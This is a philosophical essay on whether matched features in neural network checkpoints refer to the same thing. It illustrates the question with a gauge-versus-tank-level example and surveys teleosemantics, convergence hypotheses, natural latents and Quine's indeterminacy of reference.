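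A more popular solution relies on functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved them for pumping it, and a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske applied this idea to representations, in an approach now called teleosemantics. A state has the function of tracking something, and so stands for it, if evolution or learning kept the state because it tracked that thing. If the state becomes active when the thing is absent, it misrepresents. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, report broad agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that representing something requires both an informational link to it and a suitable history of selection or learning.

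Function does not always single out one referent, as an example of Dretske's shows. Some marine bacteria cannot tolerate the oxygen-rich water near the surface. They contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere align with the Earth's magnetic field and so lead the bacteria down. If someone moves such a bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it swims up and dies. Its magnets could stand for the direction of the field, in which case they were correct and the bacterium was unlucky, or for the direction of oxygen-poor water, in which case they were wrong. Evolution kept the magnets because the two directions coincided, so their function fits either reading.

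Millikan answers that the magnet stands for what the rest of the organism needs to succeed, which is oxygen-poor water. Dretske doubted that such a simple organism settles the matter, and he later gave most weight to individual learning, in which a state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), asks which correlation most directly explains how a system achieves the outcomes that evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilised. The magnetic field corresponds to the gauge reading, and the oxygen-poor water to the level in the tank.

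### Swampman

If content requires a history, something without a history has no content. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson thought Swampman could not mean what he meant by "house", since it had never learned the word. Many people find this absurd and take it as a reason to reject historical theories.

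Shea accepts that Swampman represents nothing in its first moments. Explaining behaviour by correct representation makes sense only if some outcomes count as successes, and in his view nothing has yet made any of Swampman's outcomes a success. But this soon changes, because Swampman starts to learn and its behaviour starts to contribute to its survival, and either process can give its states functions.

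The neural network version of Swampman is a random number generator that happens to output the exact weights of a trained checkpoint. A crosscoder would match all the features of the two networks, but on a historical theory only the trained network's features would refer to anything. An ordinary copy of a checkpoint is different, because copying carries over what training produced. Shea's reply helps less here than it does with Swampman, because a network with frozen weights does not learn from what happens to it, except perhaps within a single prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that picking up a task from examples in a prompt is a genuine but temporary form of learning.

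So a historical theorist has to say that two networks that behave identically on every input can differ completely in what their features refer to. Someone who wants reference to explain what a model does will find this hard to accept. The historical theorist can answer that reference instead explains why the model has these features and what it means for them to be wrong.

### The tank feature under further training

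These theories imply different things about what the tank feature refers to once we add some details about training. Suppose that the early checkpoint has learned only to predict the text of the logs. The staff shut the inlet valve whenever the gauge reads full, even if the gauge is stuck, and the feature helps the model predict their note about the valve. The developers then train the model to answer "Is the tank full?" and reward answers that agree with a dipstick. The feature comes to make the model answer "yes". This answer is right for 1,980 of the 2,000 entries that activate the feature, so training has few errors to correct, and the feature's activations stay the same.

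On a theory like Kripke's that leaves out the speaker's intentions, the feature's referent stays the same. The later checkpoint's weights developed from the earlier one's, so the feature inherits its referent, just as Luke inherits the referent of "Peano". The feature's role has changed, but a name can keep its referent through much larger changes in what people believe and do.

The theory is less helpful about what the referent is. Ostertag raises this problem for "water". The word's history cannot explain why it refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen. Similarly, nearly all the entries that activate the feature involve both a full reading and a full tank. A theory of inheritance can therefore imply that the referent has not changed without determining whether it was the reading or the level.

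On Evans's theory, new data can change the referent. Suppose the later training also includes 18,000 entries from a plant without gauges, where staff write "full" after using a dipstick, and the feature is active on all of them. Nine-tenths of the entries that activate the feature then come from a full tank with no gauge involved. The tank's level may have become the feature's dominant source, as the island did for "Madagascar".

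Millikan's and Shea's theories imply a change even without the second plant. Before the dipstick training, the feature was useful because it tracked the reading. It correctly predicted the note about the valve in all 2,000 entries, whereas a feature that tracked the level would have failed in the 20 entries where the gauge had stuck. After the training, answers based on the feature earn rewards because it tracks the level, so its activity in those 20 entries, which used to be correct, is now an error. This is hidden drift, because the direction, the activations and the top examples have not changed.

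The feature's role may also stay the same. The early checkpoint might already have used the feature to answer "yes", because the logs contain conversations in which operators rely on the gauge. The dipstick rewards would then give the feature a new function while the model continued to use it as before. Comparing the two checkpoints would not reveal the change, though the developers' records of what they rewarded might.

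There are two ways to resist this result. One is to treat the feature like the magnet and say that its function is still to register the reading, which the rest of the model now uses as evidence of the level. The other is to deny that training gives a function to a feature it doesn't change. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires states to survive further training because they carry useful information. But a feature might also survive because nothing in training selected against it. Developers could test this by training a copy of the early checkpoint with random rewards. If the feature survived equally well there, its survival in the original would not be good evidence that its function is to track the level.

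### Do language models refer at all?

Much of the recent debate is about a more basic question, whether anything a language model produces refers to the world. Cappelen and Dever (2021) address it in *Making AI Intelligible* with an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's architecture does not explain this, because the same architecture trained on different data could have learned to rate political affiliation.

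Cappelen and Dever look to the network's causal history, which includes millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. They also argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to human beings and need adapting. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote a principle from them that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. This principle is close to Evans's theory.

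Mandelkern and Linzen stay closer to Kripke. They argue that the word "Peano" in a language model's training text has a history that leads back to Peano, so the model does not learn from bare strings of symbols. A model that learned the word from people's writing may therefore refer to him, just as Luke does. If referring also requires an intention, they think a very slight one could be enough, such as a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

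Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs are meaningless. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, they say, so every expression needs a speaker's intention to determine what it is about. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, only the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The speaker need not be able to put this intention into words. It is enough that a concept of the animal leads the speaker to say "bat". In their view, a model has no such concepts, because it processes tokens and learns only to predict them. They conclude that readers themselves supply what they call "ersatz" meaning.

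Their case against concepts in models is weaker than their case for intentions in speech. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whatever the word refers to, and has a single vector for "Muhammad" although millions of people have that name. This is true of the vector with which a token enters the network, but later layers add information from the surrounding text. The activations for "bat" therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket, and researchers look for features in these later activations. Learning to predict tokens can also produce states that track more than tokens. In a 2026 post on the final version of their article, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite models trained on board games that encode board positions in ways that affect their outputs.

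Hattiangadi and Schoubye's better objection to Cappelen and Dever is that not every effect represents its cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they require a function as well as a causal link. In their view, text provides the link indirectly, through the people who wrote it, much as most people can think about enriched uranium without having been near any. Training that rewards truthful answers provides the function. They think a camera or a robot body isn't necessary for reference. It isn't sufficient either, because a model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of connection to the world but considers the problem unsolved.

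However, the function may not be the one Coelho Mollo and Millière need. In the procedure they describe, human workers rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. This favours internal states that track what the workers would approve of, which matches the facts only as far as the workers' judgements do. The disjunction problem therefore arises again for the whole model, because the function of its states could be to track either approval or the facts.

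### A model's words and its features

An argument about a model's words does not automatically apply to its features. A model can perhaps borrow the referents of its words from the community that uses them, but no community uses its features. Nobody has used the tank feature to name anything. The label "tank full" is the researchers' phrase, and it keeps its ordinary English meaning whatever happens to the feature. If the model writes "The tank is full", the sentence may be about the level because English speakers use those words for it, even if the feature that produced the sentence stands for the reading.

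Conversely, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could be right that a model's sentences are meaningless even if some of its features refer. Their requirement of an intention cannot apply to every representation, because the intention behind a word already involves a concept that refers to something. If that concept also needed an intention, that intention would involve another concept, and so on without end. Some inner states must therefore get their reference from another source, and causal links and functions are the obvious candidates.

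Lucie asks about features too. She points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit and asks what the number 13,483 in its output means. The bank replies that it means nothing on its own. On a functional theory, whether the bank is right depends on whether training kept the neuron's response because it tracked something. Even if it did, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that the content may be "alien" and match no human concept. The tank feature, for instance, might stand for some condition that combines the reading with what the staff are about to do, rather than for the reading or the level.

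### Meaning in two parts

Role theorists can accept the Twin Earth argument if, like Block, they treat internal role and reference as separate parts of meaning. The two speakers share the first part, called narrow content, but differ in the second, called wide content. Narrow content explains why both speakers go to the tap when they are thirsty. Wide content determines which liquid their beliefs are about, and so whether those beliefs are true. Similarly, everyone follows the same rule in using the word "I" for whoever is speaking, but the person it refers to changes with the speaker.

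Putnam also held that meaning has several components, which for "water" include its extension and a stereotype, roughly that of a colourless, tasteless liquid that quenches thirst. A competent speaker needs to know the stereotype but not the extension. When researchers label a feature from its top examples, the label captures something like the stereotype.

Critics have asked whether the inner part counts as meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this doubt even about "and", the role theorist's best example. An electrical component can follow the same pattern as "and", giving an output only when both its inputs are on, without expressing anything. They conclude that the pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if the things it connects already have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think structure may be enough for logical words, though not for words like "dog" or "tank".

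Dividing meaning in this way keeps the role view as an account of one part of meaning, but we can no longer infer from the same role that two features have the same referent. If teleosemantics is right, even adding the same surroundings, as Block does, doesn't justify that inference, because training must also have given the feature the same function in both models. Two checkpoints of one model often process the same kind of text about the same world, but their histories always differ because the later checkpoint has been trained further.

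## The view that a shared world makes matched features refer alike

Two checkpoints never have exactly the same history, but they usually learn about the same world, and some machine-learning researchers think the shared world matters more. They argue that a model must capture the world's structure to predict well, and that there are few ways to capture it. Models that predict well should therefore divide the world in the same way. If they do, the most likely explanation of a matched feature is that both models represent the same thing, so a match is evidence, though not proof, of a common referent.

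### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known form of this argument comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, training images and texts are the shadows, and the models are supposed to recover the things that cast them.

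Like Laakso and Cottrell, Huh and colleagues compare how two networks relate inputs to one another. A network's kernel gives the similarity of any two inputs as the inner product of their activations, *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩. Two networks are aligned to the extent that their kernels agree. Huh and colleagues mostly measure this by the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each of *n* inputs, they list the *k* inputs that network A places closest to it, do the same for network B, and count the inputs that appear on both lists:

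$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

To compare a vision model with a language model, they give one a picture from Wikipedia and the other its caption.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also agreed more with vision models. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance. But the two models still share, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement.

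They suggest several reasons for convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, larger models are more likely to reach the best one that remains, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. There, each event *z* has a picture and a caption, and each of these identifies the event uniquely. A learner trains on pairs of observations and has to distinguish those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. The kernel of the best such learner is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information

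$$K(x_a,x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)},$$

which measures how much more often two observations occur together than they would by chance. Replacing every event by its picture, or every picture by its caption, leaves these probabilities unchanged. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions therefore arrive at the same kernel.

The proof also shows why convergence is poor evidence about reference. The kernel is the same for events, pictures and captions, so it fits the events no better than it fits their appearances. Even when convergence is certain, we cannot tell from the learned structure whether a representation stands for what happened or for how it looked. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning.

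Real observations also lose information. A gauge can read full when the tank is not, so the reading does not identify the tank's level, and the proof does not cover entries in which the two differ. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect the information shared by two kinds of input to cap their alignment, and they found that more detailed captions increased alignment.

The hypothesis is least reassuring about checkpoints, because the evidence for convergence concerns strong models and an early checkpoint is a weak one. If further training gives a model a better picture of reality, its representations have to change along the way. A feature that stood for the gauge's reading might therefore come to stand for the tank's level, and convergence would then cause hidden drift.

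### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation between two models' concepts. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Two conditions give her that assurance:

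$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda]\qquad\text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\approx 0,\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\approx 0\qquad\text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, neither observable helps her predict the other. *H* is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Redundancy therefore means that she can work out Λ from either observable alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

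In an invented example, a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. *X*₁ is a batch of ten flips and *X*₂ is a second batch of ten. Mediation holds exactly, because someone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. Redundancy very nearly holds, because ten flips almost always show which way the coin is biased. Only a five–five split, which happens about 0.15% of the time, leaves the two biases equally likely. On average, one batch reduces the uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to about 0.003 bits. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent. The result of the first flip is not a natural latent, because the second batch does not reveal it.

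Suppose that Alice uses the bias as her latent, while Bob has no notion of bias and remembers the whole first batch. His latent also mediates between the two batches, because someone who already has the full first batch learns nothing more from seeing that batch again. The theorem guarantees that Alice can still compute the bias from what Bob remembers, because any latent that mediates between the batches must contain whatever they have in common, including the bias. Conversely, Bob could use either batch alone as his latent, so Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from his only if she can compute it from each batch. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

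The guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions fail. When mediation is exact, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known is at most twice the redundancy error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's bias can be anything between 0 and 1, and Carol notes whether most of 1,000 flips came up heads. A nearly fair coin may give a different majority in the next 1,000 flips, so the redundancy error is 0.058 bits and the bound is about 0.12 bits.

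A theorem that allows an error of 0.12 bits cannot distinguish the gauge's reading from the tank's level. In the 10,000 log entries, knowing the reading leaves an average of only 0.016 bits of uncertainty about the level, and knowing the level leaves 0.020 bits about the reading.

Which latent is natural also depends on the choice of observables. Two photographs of the gauge, taken a minute apart, share the reading, even if the gauge has stuck. A dipstick measurement and a weighing of the tank share the level. The reading and the level are each natural latents over some part of the plant, so the conditions do not favour either as the referent of a feature.

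### When the predictions change

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the two observables. Changing the world model tends to break this assumption, because a model that has learned something new usually makes different predictions. For instance, given a reading of "full" and a note about a jammed float, the two checkpoints predict different responses from the staff.

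If the checkpoints still make the same predictions about two other observables, the guarantee holds for those. Many concepts that the new knowledge does not affect can therefore still be translated, but the tank feature is suspect because of the predictions that did change.

Nearly identical predictions may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a follow-up to earlier work on the theorem, raises this as a potential weakness. Mixing in a small amount of a second distribution can change which latents are natural while barely changing the overall probabilities. This is a concern for the tank example, since a model that learns about stuck gauges adds a rare second way for the plant to behave.

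A companion post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, offers a partial repair. It proves that a latent which is robustly natural for a mixture is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. The post was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car, which is close to asking what makes two matched features the same. In the tank example, a robustly natural latent would have to be natural both when the gauge works and when it is stuck.

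Even a perfect translation doesn't require matching features. The theorem guarantees only that Alice can compute her latent from Bob's, and in the coin example Bob had no variable for the bias. To establish that a direction found by an interpretability method is a latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, someone would also have to show that it mediates between two parts of what the model observes.

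### Same predictions, same representations?

A theorem about language models themselves reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set out this result, which builds on earlier work by others. The last layer of a next-token model turns a context *x* into a vector *f*(*x*) of *M* numbers. Each token *y* also has a vector *g*(*y*), and the probability that *y* comes next is

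$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)} .$$

Dividing the probability of *y* by that of a fixed reference token *y*₀ removes the sum. The logarithm of the ratio is *f*(*x*)ᵀ(*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)), which is linear in *f*(*x*).

Suppose that a second model, with vectors *f*′ and *g*′ of the same length, gives every token the same probability in every context. These logarithms are then equal in the two models. Take *M* tokens and make the differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) the columns of a matrix *L*, and do the same for *L*′ in the second model. It follows that

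$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=A\,f'(x)\quad\text{with}\quad A=L^{-\top}L'^\top .$$

This is linear identifiability, which means that the predictions determine the last layer up to an invertible linear transformation. *L* is invertible if the token vectors point in enough different directions. This requirement is part of what Nielsen and colleagues call the diversity condition. They think models like GPT-2 easily meet this condition because they have around 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

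Under the theorem, every direction φ in the first model has a counterpart *A*ᵀφ in the second that gives the same projection on every input, including every entry with a stuck gauge. But the theorem covers only the last layer, whereas Lindsey and colleagues trained their large crosscoder on a middle one. It also requires the two models to make identical predictions on every input, which two checkpoints with different world models will not do.

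Nielsen and colleagues proved that the conclusion can fail when the predictions are only nearly identical. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and which ordinary training in effect minimises. In their construction, two models agree on the most likely answer to every input but arrange the answers' vectors differently. Lengthening these vectors makes both models more confident, so their disagreement about unlikely answers hardly affects the divergence. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, stayed at 0.001 or below.

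They found something similar in two image classifiers trained in the same way from different starting points. One placed the cluster of trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed it between automobiles and horses. The classifiers had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between them was only 0.55. Because their divergence was about 1.1, this shows that equally good models can differ inside, but not that near-identical ones do. In other experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large models may be less prone to the problem.

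A second paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), proved that a stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar last layers. This measure is the distance between the two models' logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and even then the bound on the squared distance is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor more than 23 million. This weakness had practical effects in the paper's experiments, where small image models trained to imitate a larger model's probabilities could lose concepts that a simple linear classifier could read from the larger model. Training on the logits preserved these concepts better.

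Ordinary prediction loss gives rare cases the least weight, so a researcher who compares two checkpoints by it could miss a change in what the tank feature refers to. Such a change might affect only what the model predicts when a float has jammed.

### How much do models converge?

The theorems describe what would follow from shared predictions, but how much real models converge is an empirical question. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size had inflated the earlier evidence. One measure they examine, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' similarities for all pairs of inputs, not just for neighbours. CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose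 from.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that the pictures no longer go with the right text, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many repetitions show what scores arise by chance. If τ is a score that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\Big).$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, for instance, becomes 0.20.

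Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since agreement on all distances would imply agreement on neighbours.

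Later work disputes both halves of this result. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction can remove a trend. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, and as models in a family get larger, the highest chance level can rise faster than the score. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop that Shi and colleagues could predict from properties of the individual models. When they chose the layers in advance, the correction did not change the trend's sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

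The local agreement depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the test set from 1,024 picture–caption pairs to a million and found that alignment rose less clearly with language ability. With ten neighbours per input, the overlap collapsed. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the finer comparison, since the ten nearest of a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. The overlap was nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew with the test set. Vision and language models thus seem to agree much better about which inputs are among the nearest 1% than about which few are nearest.

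*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relations among inputs converge while exact geometry does not, a position between the Platonic and Aristotelian ones. Part of its evidence comes from spanning trees, networks of short links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence adds little to the neighbour scores.

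Coarse agreement supports the idea that models divide the world in similar ways, but it does little to distinguish two referents as close as a gauge's reading and the level it is meant to measure. All these scores are also averages over whole layers. If a later checkpoint gave the 20 entries with a stuck gauge entirely new neighbours, those entries' own contribution to the average over 10,000 entries would fall by at most 0.002.

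### Content and alignment

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that even perfect alignment would not settle what a model's states refer to. They accept "representation" as a useful engineering term for a model's internal encoding, but they object that Huh and colleagues move from this sense to the philosophical one, in which a representation is about something. Alignment scores compare how two systems organise the same inputs. They do not explain why a state stands for one of the things it varies with and not another, which is the disjunction problem again. Landau and Keren consider the evidence compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

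Landau and Keren also cite the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that this worry has practical consequences. But the correction addresses a different problem. Shuffling the captions tests whether a similarity between models exceeds chance, and no result of that test would determine what the models' states are about. More usefully, Landau and Keren propose that researchers identify which internal states carry content, what those states contribute to success or failure at a task, and which later parts of the model use them.

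*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is no agreement even on what the models are supposed to converge to. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that independently trained systems share a good deal of structure but reject the Platonic explanation. The structure might come from the training algorithms or from how human brains process information, or it might be specific to human surroundings on Earth. In the plant, two models might agree about the tank because the same staff wrote all the logs from the same gauge.

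### Newman's objection

An argument from 1928 poses a problem for any attempt to derive reference from structure. Bertrand Russell held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection with enough members has any structure you like.

Suppose that a model has three features, A, B and C, of which only A and B are close together. Assign A to the Moon, B to a teaspoon and C to the Eiffel Tower, and define a relation that holds between the Moon and the teaspoon and between no other two of these things. The features now correspond perfectly to the three objects. The same trick works for any relation *R* among features and any one-to-one assignment *m* of features to objects. Define a relation *R*\* among the objects by

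$$R^*\big(m(a),m(b)\big)\ \text{holds exactly when}\ R(a,b)\ \text{holds},$$

and the correspondence is guaranteed. If structure alone fixed reference, the features could refer to anything at all. (Permutation arguments, which aim to show that there is no fact about reference, exploit the same freedom.)

One reply is that invented relations do not count. Only the definition connects the Moon with a teaspoon, whereas colours are similar whether or not anyone defines the similarity. Once the relations are given, structure can constrain a great deal. Ramidi and Scharp describe experiments by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched the classes in a vision model to those in a language model without any paired examples, using only the relations within each model. Ten classes allow more than 3.6 million pairings, and in a small test the method reached up to 100% accuracy. A larger version classified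 images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class set, with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

This is impressive evidence that two models' structures are similar enough for us to identify counterparts. But the method only relates one set of internal states to another, so it can pair the region for pictures of cats with the region for the word "cat" without showing that either stands for cats.

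In another reply, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) grants that correspondences are easy to find, but holds that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. The standard example is a rat's place cells, each of which is most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses the connections between these cells to find a short way to a goal, and the plan succeeds because the connections mirror the layout of the place. The same cells could also be mapped to unrelated objects, such as teaspoons, but that mapping would not explain where the rat goes.

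Language models have correspondences of this kind too. In some, similarities between the activations for colour words modestly match how similar the colours look. In others, activity along certain directions varies with the dates of events. Williams warns against inferring representation from these findings alone. A correspondence may be a coincidence, or it may exist only because the structure in the world resembles another structure that explains the model's success more directly. For a model that reads and writes only text, the obvious candidate for that other structure is one in the text. He still considers it a serious possibility that such models represent the world.

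The tank feature has the same kind of rival, because its activity corresponds to the level partly because the level corresponds to the reading. Whether the reading or the level more directly explains the model's success depends on whether training rewarded predicting the staff's notes or answering the dipstick questions. Use can rule out teaspoons and perhaps decide between the reading and the level, but this brings back teleosemantics' appeal to function, so a shared world and a shared structure are not enough on their own to settle what the feature refers to.

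### A common referent and a known one

Two thermometers whose readings rise and fall together all year are probably measuring the same thing, but their agreement does not show whether they are measuring the temperature of the air or of the wall behind them. Similarly, a match between features in two models can be evidence that both features refer to the same thing without being evidence of what that thing is.

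In the tank example, suppose that each checkpoint's feature is active exactly when its referent is present, and that the two features, recorded separately, agree on all of 100 random log entries. If the features share a referent, they were certain to agree. If one stands for the reading and the other for the level, they differ only on the 20 entries with a stuck gauge, and a random sample of 100 misses all of those about 82% of the time. The agreement therefore favours a common referent by a factor of only 1/0.82, or about 1.2. Comparing all 10,000 entries would settle whether the features share a referent. But agreement on either the sample or the full log gives no evidence that they stand for the reading rather than the level, because two features for the reading would agree exactly as well as two features for the level.

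The assumption that a feature's activity changes with its referent is also generous. If Millikan or Shea is right, training can change a feature's function, and therefore its referent, while its activity stays the same on every entry. Two features would then be just as likely to agree perfectly if they had different referents as if they shared one.

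## The view that there is no further fact about reference

Causes, functions and structure each leave more than one candidate for what the tank feature stands for. Some philosophers conclude that if we knew what activates a feature and how the model would behave in every possible case, there would be no further fact to discover about what the feature refers to. Philosophers call such views deflationary.

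### A rabbit runs past

In 1960, the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating the language of a people no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then checks the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations. Even if the speaker agrees in exactly the situations in which an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?", the word may not apply to rabbits. It could apply to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. These are present whenever a rabbit is, and anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a stage and a part.

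The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one a minute ago, since a rabbit lasts that long and a brief stage doesn't. But the linguist must first translate "is the same as". If the linguist translates the speaker's phrase as "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers fit stages just as well. Quine thought that a translator can always make such adjustments, so that everything speakers are disposed to say fits several incompatible accounts of what their words refer to.

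The tank is a milder case than the rabbit, because the gauge's reading and the tank's level differ in 20 of the 10,000 log entries. A rabbit is never present without its stages, so the linguist can't observe one without the other to learn which the word applies to.

### Every name changes, every sentence survives

Quine later generalised the argument with what he called proxy functions, which assign a different proxy to each object. A translator then reinterprets every word to match, so a predicate that applied to certain objects now applies to their proxies. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout, gives an example in which each object's proxy is the whole world minus that object. "Harry" then refers to the world minus Harry, "is tall" applies to the world minus a tall thing, and "Harry is tall" is still true.

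Hilary Putnam, who devised the Twin Earth argument, published a similar argument in 1981. It works even with three objects. *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds 1994) discusses a function *f* that takes London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, and the Moon to London. Suppose these are the only objects and only London is foggy today.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
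|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | applies to London | applies to Everest |
| "is older than" | Moon–Everest, Moon–London, Everest–London | London–Moon, London–Everest, Moon–Everest |

"London is foggy" now means that Everest is among the things "is foggy" applies to, which is true. "The Moon is older than London" is now about the pair London–Everest, which is on the new list, so it is also true. "London is older than Everest" was false and is still false, because the pair Everest–Moon is not on the new list.

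The result holds for every sentence. Write *F* for the set of things to which a predicate applies and *f*[*F*] for the set of their proxies. Since no two objects share a proxy,

$$f(a)\in f[F]\quad\text{exactly when}\quad a\in F,$$

and the same is true of pairs. Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences built from them with "not" and "and", whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Something is foggy" also keeps its truth value, because the proxies are the same three objects in a different order.

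Putnam extended the argument to possible situations. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in any situation where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual referents. In all other situations, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and no cherry is on a quark. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same situations as before.

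The argument applies to a model's features as well as to words. We could reassign the features' referents in the same way without changing the model's weights, activations or outputs, so no experiment on the model could show that one assignment is right and the other wrong.

Reynolds objects that the new interpretation does not fit all of Quine's evidence. Someone who came to believe that Everest had never existed would still agree that London is foggy, but would no longer accept the reinterpreted sentence, which is about Everest. This is a good objection to Quine, who argued from the evidence for translations to a conclusion about reference. It does not affect the table, because the table concerns which sentences are true, not which ones people would accept.

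### The function and the gloss

Quine's and Putnam's arguments apply to all language, including the words researchers use to report their results. The philosopher Frances Egan holds a more modest view, in which she takes public language for granted and deflates only the content of internal states. Her version is more useful for features.

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan discusses a filter from David Marr's theory of vision. The filter smooths the light intensities in the retinal image and computes how sharply they change from point to point. It would compute the same mathematical function if it were part of an ear, or on a planet where light behaved differently. But its results help an animal to see only in environments where sharp changes in intensity tend to mark the edges of objects.

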